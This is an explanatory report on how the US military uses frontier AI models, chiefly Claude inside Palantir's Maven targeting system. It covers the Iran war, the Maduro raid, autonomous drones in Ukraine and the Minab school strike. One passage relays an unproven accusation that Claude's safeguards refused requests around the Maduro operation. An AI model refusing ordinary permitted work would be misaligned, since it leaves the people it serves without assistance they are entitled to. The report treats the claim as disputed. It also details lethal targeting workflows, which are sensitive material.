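# Military and intelligence use of frontier AI and the role of AI developers in national security

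## What is frontier AI, and how did its developers come to work with armed forces?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these are the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such models to sort intelligence, plan operations, write software and help choose targets. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the main customer is the Department of Defense. The administration has also called it the Department of War since September 2025, and this report calls it the Pentagon.

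None of these companies started out as a defence supplier. At the beginning of 2024, OpenAI still had a written ban on military use of its models, and Google had a public pledge not to build AI for weapons. By mid-2025, both had Pentagon contracts.

### Narrow systems and general ones

The first AI that militaries adopted was mostly narrow. The main example is computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. To build it, people mark footage to show every truck or building they want the software to find. A neural network adjusts itself until its marks match theirs, and can then mark objects in new footage. The Pentagon's first big effort of this kind began with 38 classes of objects, according to *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, a 2017 Department of Defense account. A network trained to recognize those classes can't read a report or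 answer a question about what the trucks are doing.

A frontier model can at least attempt all of that. Most frontier models are large language models (LLMs), which developers train on enormous amounts of web text, books and computer code, and which produce text, code and plans. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes frontier models from earlier AI by their breadth. Both use deep learning, but the older systems tended to do one job each.

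The memorandum in that title, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024, defines a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", measured by public benchmarks or similar tests. The Trump administration rescinded it in June 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the memorandum outdated, but people still use the term in about this sense. Which models qualify changes as newer ones improve. Claude 3.5 was a frontier model when it reached classified government computers in 2024, but it is no longer considered one.

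Using general-purpose models for military work has drawbacks. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, who said the company was offering the military general-purpose models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for such work. The abilities of general models are also uneven. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, listed counting the objects in an image among the tasks that leading systems still did badly. Narrow vision software had been doing that job for the Pentagon for years. The newer systems have therefore mostly been added to the older ones rather than replacing them.

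### Agents, refusals, usage policies and classified networks

A chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent is a model that uses software tools to keep working towards a goal over many steps. An agent might search a database, write a short program to analyse the results, fix the program if it fails and draft a summary, all without a person approving each step. The same model can serve as a chatbot or an agent, depending on the software around it and how much it is allowed to do on its own.

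Developers have two main ways to limit what customers do with a model. The first is refusal, in which the model declines a request because of its training or because of filters the developer has added. Refusals take effect immediately, wherever the model is running. The second is a usage policy, the developer's written list of what customers may and may not do. A customer that breaks the policy can lose access to the model, but only if somebody notices the breach.

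Usage rules and model refusals are both negotiable. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows contracts that tailor the rules to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Refusals have also come up in contract talks, though the evidence is unclear. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its models refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

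The last term is the classified network, a government computer network cleared for secret or top-secret material. The Pentagon grades the cloud systems that may hold its data by "Impact Level", and levels 6 and 7 are the relevant ones here. Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* describes Impact Level 6 as reserved for systems whose data are critical to national security. An officer on such a network can't use a chatbot through its website, so somebody has to install the model inside the network, on government-accredited hardware, and connect it to the systems already there.

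That takes long enough to shape the market. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to get its models onto classified networks. In the spring of 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that the department depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily start using others. His remarks appear in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer on the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting.

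### The layers of supply

A frontier model usually passes through several companies before a soldier or analyst uses it. The clearest example is the partnership that Anthropic and Palantir announced with Amazon Web Services (AWS) in November 2024:

- Anthropic, the developer, trained the models, Claude 3 and 3.5.
- AWS, the cloud provider, supplied the computing underneath.
- Palantir, the integrator, put Claude inside its own software, the AI Platform (AIP), in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation. Integrators connect models to military data and to the screens that people work with.
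- Defence and intelligence staff, the users, ask the questions and act on the answers.

The developer decides how the model behaves by default and which uses to forbid. The cloud provider handles security and keeps the service running. The integrator has considerable but less visible influence, because it determines which data reach the model and how the output looks to the person reading it. The user decides what to do. If a bad answer contributes to a bad decision, each party can blame another, because the fault could lie with the model, stale data, a display that presented a guess as fact, or an officer who didn't check the answer.

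The developer may also know little about how its model is used further down the chain. An American airstrike on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran killed 120 schoolchildren. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part, he did not know. His answer doesn't show whether Claude, Anthropic's model, was involved.

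Real arrangements are often more complicated than this chain. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider. Microsoft, a large defence contractor, resells OpenAI's software. Meta publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, so an agency can run Llama in its own data centre without telling Meta.

### Google and Project Maven, 2017 to 2018

The Pentagon's search for commercial AI began in earnest with drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. On 26 April 2017, Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which set up a team to deal with the problem. The team started with six members, and its first task was to field computer vision for the campaign against the Islamic State, in 90-day sprints. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic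 Scientists, its tools reached the fight quickly, even though new military equipment usually takes years or decades, and they won strong praise from intelligence staff.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, said publicly in 2017 that he hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three, and that he did not expect AI to select targets in combat "any time soon". He also thought the Pentagon could build such systems only with commercial partners. Google was one of those partners.

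The technology site Gizmodo disclosed Google's work on Maven in March 2018 (Gray, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, 2018). Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and later more than 4,000, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The Centre's *'The business of war'* records that Google defended its work on Maven as "non-offensive". Several employees resigned in May.

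Google's management gave way and confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Within days the company published a set of AI principles, as the Associated Press reported in CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The principles committed Google not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. Google said that, as a leader in such a powerful technology, it had a deep responsibility to get the use of AI right.

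The pledge did not end Google's military work, though people often remember it that way. In the same text, Google said it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The wording might not even have ruled out Maven. The main purpose of software that labels drone footage is analysis, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on what the analyst does next. The employees worried that better labels would lead to better-aimed drone strikes.

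Palantir took over as Maven's main industry partner and has kept that role since. Nolan writes that the episode left Google wary of American defence projects in general. That wariness faded, and Google did not back down when employees protested against a new Pentagon deal in 2026.

### How the rules loosened, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI was the first developer to loosen its restrictions on military use, and it did not announce the change. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that a rewrite had removed "military and warfare". The new policy still barred customers from harming others and from developing or using weapons.

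Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company deleted the ban on "military and warfare" because it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and because it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason explains the deletion better, since the ban was already easy to remember. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that the change let OpenAI support the systems behind military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. She thought it disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems that direct it.

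OpenAI made its case at more length that October, on the day of the Biden memorandum, arguing that democracies should keep the lead in AI and that the technology could help them protect people, deter adversaries and even prevent conflicts (OpenAI, 2024). It listed logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm as possible uses. It kept its rules against using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and promised to review every proposed use internally.

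Anthropic did not change its general policy but wrote exceptions into contracts. In June 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. The company's examples were identifying human trafficking and covert influence campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity, which it hoped would leave time for diplomacy. Its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons stayed in force.

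The partnership with Palantir followed in November. Anthropic's head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, said it was meant to bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified work, speed up analysis and help officials make decisions. The partnership made the distinction Anthropic had drawn in June somewhat harder to maintain, because Palantir's software supports intelligence and targeting on the same screen. Claude later supplied the language features of the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. By June 2025 Anthropic had also built Claude Gov, a set of models for classified users only. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic expected agencies to use them for analysis, operational support and strategic planning.

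Meta made Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors in the same month as the Palantir deal. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Some uses were routine, such as Oracle's tool for searching aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI's work was closer to combat, since it was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg argued that the world would settle on some open AI standard whether or not the United States took part, and that an American one would be better than a Chinese one.

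Meta also had a more practical reason to make its announcement when it did. The Chinese military was reportedly using Llama, which anyone can download, and Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* treated the announcement as a response to those reports. Gizmodo also noted that Meta was departing from its own acceptable use policy.

Google dropped its 2018 pledge in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing its new principles, Google said that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. It said democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in October 2024, with "fairness" in place of "equality". Google kept a commitment to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human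 rights, and to weigh benefits against risks case by case. The post did not mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the old list with the new one to see what Google had removed.

These statements are better evidence of how the companies wanted the public to see the change than of why it happened. None of the four companies mentioned revenue, though Maginative described developers as "eyeing both fiscal opportunities and a deeper role in national security". Google and Meta wrote of a global race for leadership in AI, but the developers were also competing with one another for the same customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

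## What do language models do inside a military targeting system?

In military targeting, language models mostly work with text. They answer questions about intelligence, summarise reports and draft options for a commander. Other software finds objects in satellite images and sends the order to whoever will fire, and a person approves the strike.

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which used Claude for its language features until OpenAI replaced Anthropic in 2026, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, but this relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines extended access to all their commands, including the reserves, in October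 2026.

### One target, step by step

Suppose a mobile missile launcher has stopped beside a warehouse. CSIS has pieced together a fairly good account of what happens next from the Pentagon's public demonstrations and Palantir's documentation. These sources show the intended process, but an actual strike may be messier.

The launcher might appear in a satellite photograph, a drone's video and an intercepted radio signal, each in a format that other military systems can't read. Ordinary software converts these feeds and puts them on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Cukor, Maven's first chief, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that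 is even roughly right, much of Maven's benefit comes from ordinary software that combines data rather than from AI.

Next, a computer-vision model scans the imagery and draws a yellow box around the launcher. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Detection took years to become useful. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) about an early trial in Somalia. The software processed each video frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. They tried it again after more tuning, and it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of them had seen.

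The yellow box is a guess, so an analyst confirms or corrects its label. People also decide whether the launcher may be attacked. In Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Shashank Joshi of The Economist describes the staff process. Intelligence officers keep a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be. Software may have begun to do part of the lawyer's job. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

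The launcher then has to be ranked against other targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that once Palantir had added Claude to Maven, commanders could list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, as a sophisticated interface that coordinates the other modules but does not directly recommend targets. The accounts could both be true if, for example, an officer types a request in plain English and Claude passes it to other software that does the ranking. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the judgement about priorities comes from the language model.

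A recommendation algorithm matches the launcher to a weapon by comparing the available aircraft or artillery on time to strike, distance and fuel. The Guardian reports that it also uses stockpile levels and each weapon's past performance against similar targets. The algorithm is more like the software parcel companies use to plan deliveries than like a chatbot. A specialist called a weaponeer still has to judge whether the match makes sense.

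Once an officer approves the strike, ordinary software writes the order in the right format and sends it to the firing unit. For Army artillery, the order goes straight into the system that already controls the guns, so nobody has to retype the coordinates (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that reaching this point used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

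Finally, drones and satellites look at the site again, and analysts judge whether the launcher is still usable. Maven stores their assessments. Klare writes that Maven can also review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Language models are well suited to reading such reports, but in July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still described faster damage assessment as a possible benefit of the models. It therefore isn't clear how much of this work Claude was doing.

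### What the language model adds

Maven uses language models through Palantir's AI Platform. One tool, Maven Threads, lets staff ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Another, Agent Studio, provides assistants that can consult an organisation's data and use its software. A third, Maven Logic, lets people without programming skills build small functions that call a language model.

Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that language models could take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. For example, a vision model might label a fuel truck in each of 500 images without connecting them. A language model given the list of labels, places and times could detect that the trucks gather at one depot every few days. An analyst could find the same pattern but might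 need much longer. Batir also said the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, which are much harder to check than a count of trucks.

Language models can also draft courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed responses and moves one forward on the same screen. The video showed features that Palantir was still planning. By March 2026, the company was describing agents that took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

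Much of the work is more routine. Before American officers can share intelligence with an ally, they have to check it against disclosure rules, which is notoriously slow. Maven has a library of those rules that staff can search with a language model. Terrill reports that, according to officials, the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that military users used 20 billion tokens a day during the Iran war. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write, so this is good evidence that people used the language tools heavily, but weaker evidence that the tools helped, because a document's tokens are counted again each time a model reads it.

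Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles in the Iran war, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. Claude may not have picked out those targets itself. Manson, who has also reported on the war, says in a Carnegie Endowment interview, Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, that the language models "aren't finding the targets through computer vision" but are speeding up the processes that lead to a decision.

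Defense One concludes that Claude was an add-on to Maven, because Maven could fuse data and assess damage before it had any language model. That seems right as a description of the software, but the military could still find an add-on hard to give up. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to depend on the system so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it.

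### How much faster is it?

The most famous staffing comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team at Georgetown University interviewed the soldiers and contractors involved and watched one of the development exercises.

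This result comes from exercises in which soldiers practised on simulated targets and later fired live rounds at practice targets, while the cell of 2003 was fighting a war. The two are also almost 20 years apart, so the comparison reflects every other improvement in military computing over that time. Frontier models cannot be the cause, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022, two years before Claude reached classified networks. Computer vision, shared data and a better workflow must account for nearly all of it.

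The only public estimate for language models specifically comes from an unnamed NGA official, who told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting becomes fifty times faster. But no method has been published for the official's estimate, and it isn't clear which steps it covers or what baseline it uses. The NGA was also responsible for Maven's vision models at the time, so it had a stake in how large the gains appeared.

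In 2024, Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In March 2026, Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director, said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Producing recommendations is much easier than making good decisions about them, so the two figures are not comparable. If a cell of 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour evenly and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

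The largest target counts come from the Iran war. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, and officials use the same figure for the full 38-day air campaign.

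The first day was not typical, however. Central Command had counted more than 1,250 targets struck after two days, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, and more than 2,000 after four. Three weeks in, the pace was 300 to 500 a day, and the average for the whole campaign was about 340. The pace most likely fell because the opening strikes used up a list that planners had prepared in advance. If so, the thousand targets of the first day are poor evidence of how quickly Maven can find new ones.

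Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports a better figure for that purpose. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that forces engaged them in real time. Fast detection and matching should matter most for these targets, but there is no public figure for how many of the 4,000 a force without Maven would have hit.

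Two officials responsible for these systems give them a great deal of credit. In written testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) said that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets, a figure that covers the entire campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

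Even if one targeting process takes seconds, the formal cycle for planning air strikes still allows 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Planners have to find each aircraft a crew, a suitable weapon, an escort and fuel from a tanker. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that in recent practice planners did much of the coordination on targets in Excel and PowerPoint. A separate process handles urgent targets, but only a few aircraft wait on call for it. Faster targeting also uses up munitions sooner. Stanley has said since the war that the conflict showed the need for better information on the Pentagon's munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

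None of these figures measures military success. A working missile launcher, a decoy and an empty shed each count as one struck target. Al-Monitor counts the school in Minab among the first day's targets. Caine said that the strikes had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defences and that the campaign had achieved the three military objectives the president set, as quoted in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026). These are stronger claims because they describe effects, but they come from the side that carried out the strikes.

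Manson disagreed, telling Hendrix in an interview published on 9 April that the United States had not yet achieved its aims in Iran. She cited a recent warning by Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. Jon Bateman, the Carnegie interviewer and a former Pentagon official, pointed out that the department had previously mistaken body counts for progress.

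Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of military AI, goes further and calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", given how inaccurate she says the models are. The strike totals can't confirm that either, because they don't show how often the system was wrong or how often its users noticed.

### Claude and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Much less is public about the other operation in which Claude was reportedly used. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. (The CSIS explainer on Maven mistakenly dates the raid to February.) According to The Soufan Center, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software.

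Il Foglio identifies that software as Maven, while CSIS describes it only as a Palantir system. Defense One mentions reports that Pentagon leaders planned the mission with Claude and other Anthropic tools. Planning could mean anything from drafting documents to summarising intelligence on Maduro's movements or comparing helicopter routes. There is no public record of what staff asked, what Claude answered or whether anyone acted on it, so we can learn very little about Claude from the raid's success.

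The raid later became part of the legal fight between Anthropic and the government. Il Foglio reports that a federal appeals court cited it as the main point of contention in a September 2026 ruling. According to the newspaper, administration officials accused Anthropic of endangering the operation and the people carrying it out by triggering the model's internal safeguards. If Claude refused requests during the raid, that would be important evidence about the risks of refusals in combat. But this is one party's accusation in a bitter dispute, and it doesn't establish which requests Claude refused, if any, or whether it did so during the raid or the planning.

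### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system. It finds, ranks and recommends targets, and a person decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same vision model could be used in either system. The difference is whether a person has to act after software picks a target and before a weapon hits it.

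Humans' share of the work has been shrinking. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a human, and that the software was helping computers replace people at three of them. This comes from reporting in 2023 and 2024, before Claude was introduced. The final decision to strike stayed with a human, and Cooper said in March 2026 that it always would. Pentagon policy is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson reads as closer to supervision.

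Since the 1980s, the American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch on that mode. An incoming missile is fairly easy to tell apart from other objects. Picking out a target on the ground among civilians is much harder, and by 2026 both sides in the war in Ukraine were trying to automate it.

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which The New York Times reported on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called the Molniya, flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antenna for contact with an operator. The computer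 was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images that guided the drone and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack.

Russian operators chose a petrol station as the target, and the drone's software was supposed to choose the exact aim point, probably a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men, none of whom was the target the software had selected.

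Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who are not neutral, but some of it is physical. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the parts in the photographs were its own. The Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

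Ukraine may have been the first country to kill soldiers with fully autonomous drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters went to the front in 2024 in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed, which seems sensible because the main witness sells drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has separately said that in 2026 Ukraine tested a system in occupied Crimea that selects its own targets.

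The Zaporizhzhia drone ran image recognition on a computer far too small for a frontier model, and there is no sign that it used a language model. American projects have relied on computer vision too, with mixed results. Manson has reported on two: Goalkeeper, an aerial drone that takes off from a ship, and Whiplash, which turns jet skis into armed robot boats. Maven's vision models learned to recognise Chinese destroyers in demonstrations, but sea spray on the lens could make them lose track of a ship, and fitting them to different manufacturers' drones proved difficult.

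Language models could also be used in autonomous weapons to turn spoken orders into commands for drones. In 2026 the Pentagon was running a $100 million contest to build drone swarms that a soldier could direct by voice, with instructions as simple as "go left". Manson reported that xAI was taking part and that OpenAI was supporting two bids. Anthropic also applied, but the Pentagon did not select it.

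## How reliable are the models, and do their users check them?

A person still approves the strikes that Maven recommends, so safety depends on how good the recommendations are and how well people check them. A strike on an Iranian school is the best-documented case in which officials say staff relied too much on a military AI system. Experiments suggest that such overreliance is common, even among experts. The evidence that models misbehave comes almost entirely from civilian tests, because armed forces publish very little about how their models perform.

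### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International reported 156 dead, 120 of them children, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

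Bloomberg's main sources were officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously. They described a series of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

The failures began with the main American intelligence database, which still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The land had once been part of a Guard naval compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but by 2016 a fence and a separate entrance divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. One reason the entry was out of date may be that few people were looking at the site. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than on Iran's navy, according to a New York Times story that the Oman Observer ran as *U.S. at fault in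 Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

In 2019 at least one analyst logged remarks about changes at the site, but the system they used had no connection to the database that informs targeting. American intelligence had this warning for almost seven years, and it never reached the people choosing targets.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials also relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown walls that were standing by 2017, so either the imagery was older than reported or nobody recognised what it showed.

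Staff were also under time pressure. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before it. Staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. They entered the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such a list, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's aims, took staff hours in past conflicts, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

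People still reviewed the site at several later stages, but The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Repeated approvals are much weaker evidence that a target is sound if every reviewer relies on the same database entry.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have started from different information. They help draw up no-strike lists, check that targets are military sites, and tell commanders where civilians are concentrated, according to Michigan Public (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although SAN reports that the command later refilled a handful of the posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine, and officials blamed its absence on both the cuts and a decision to leave the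 team out of planning.

It is unclear whether a review by these teams would have saved the school. It seems more likely to have helped than another look at the same file, because the teams map the civilians around a target instead of starting from its military label.

Some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, according to the officials. These staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, and said that users of tools like Maven often come to expect things the contract does not provide for.

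Since the strike, Palantir has built a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. If the feature is as new as it sounds, Central Command staff had been relying on a check that did not yet exist.

### How much of this was AI's fault?

The first officials to speak about the strike mostly said AI was not to blame. In March, investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools had caused the mistake, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Klare notes that they called the mistake "human error in wartime". In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), sources also thought an intelligence error was the probable cause.

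Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the walls, and an internet search might have been enough, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. His sources said that the military has vision software for comparing images. But reviewers normally request that comparison only if a target looks odd, and their outdated information gave them little reason to think this one did.

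These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The label was already wrong before planning for the strike began, so "human error" seems to describe the source of the mistake correctly, but it doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake in time. Relying on software for a check it doesn't perform is also a human error, but one that the software makes possible.

CNN reported in July, in a story carried by KEYT, that the targeting databases already carried warnings that some records on Iran were badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. If CNN is right, the commanders were bypassing warnings they already had, which is a different failure from trusting a machine too much, and an extra warning from Maven might not have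 helped. Both failures could have occurred, with some staff trusting the software too much while their superiors ignored it.

There is no public evidence that Claude picked out the Minab school. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the strike did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that Claude powered. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role. The strike is therefore good evidence about how people behave around a fast targeting system, but almost no evidence about how accurate language models are.

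A United Nations fact-finding mission judged the strike in September without needing to settle the question of AI. It concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not missed the base next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission said that the American failure to update the targeting databases and confirm that the building was military "went beyond mere negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. Its evidence included interviews with 73 people, satellite imagery, photographs, videos and information from experts, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the finding isn't legally binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and the White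 House dismissed the body that commissioned it.

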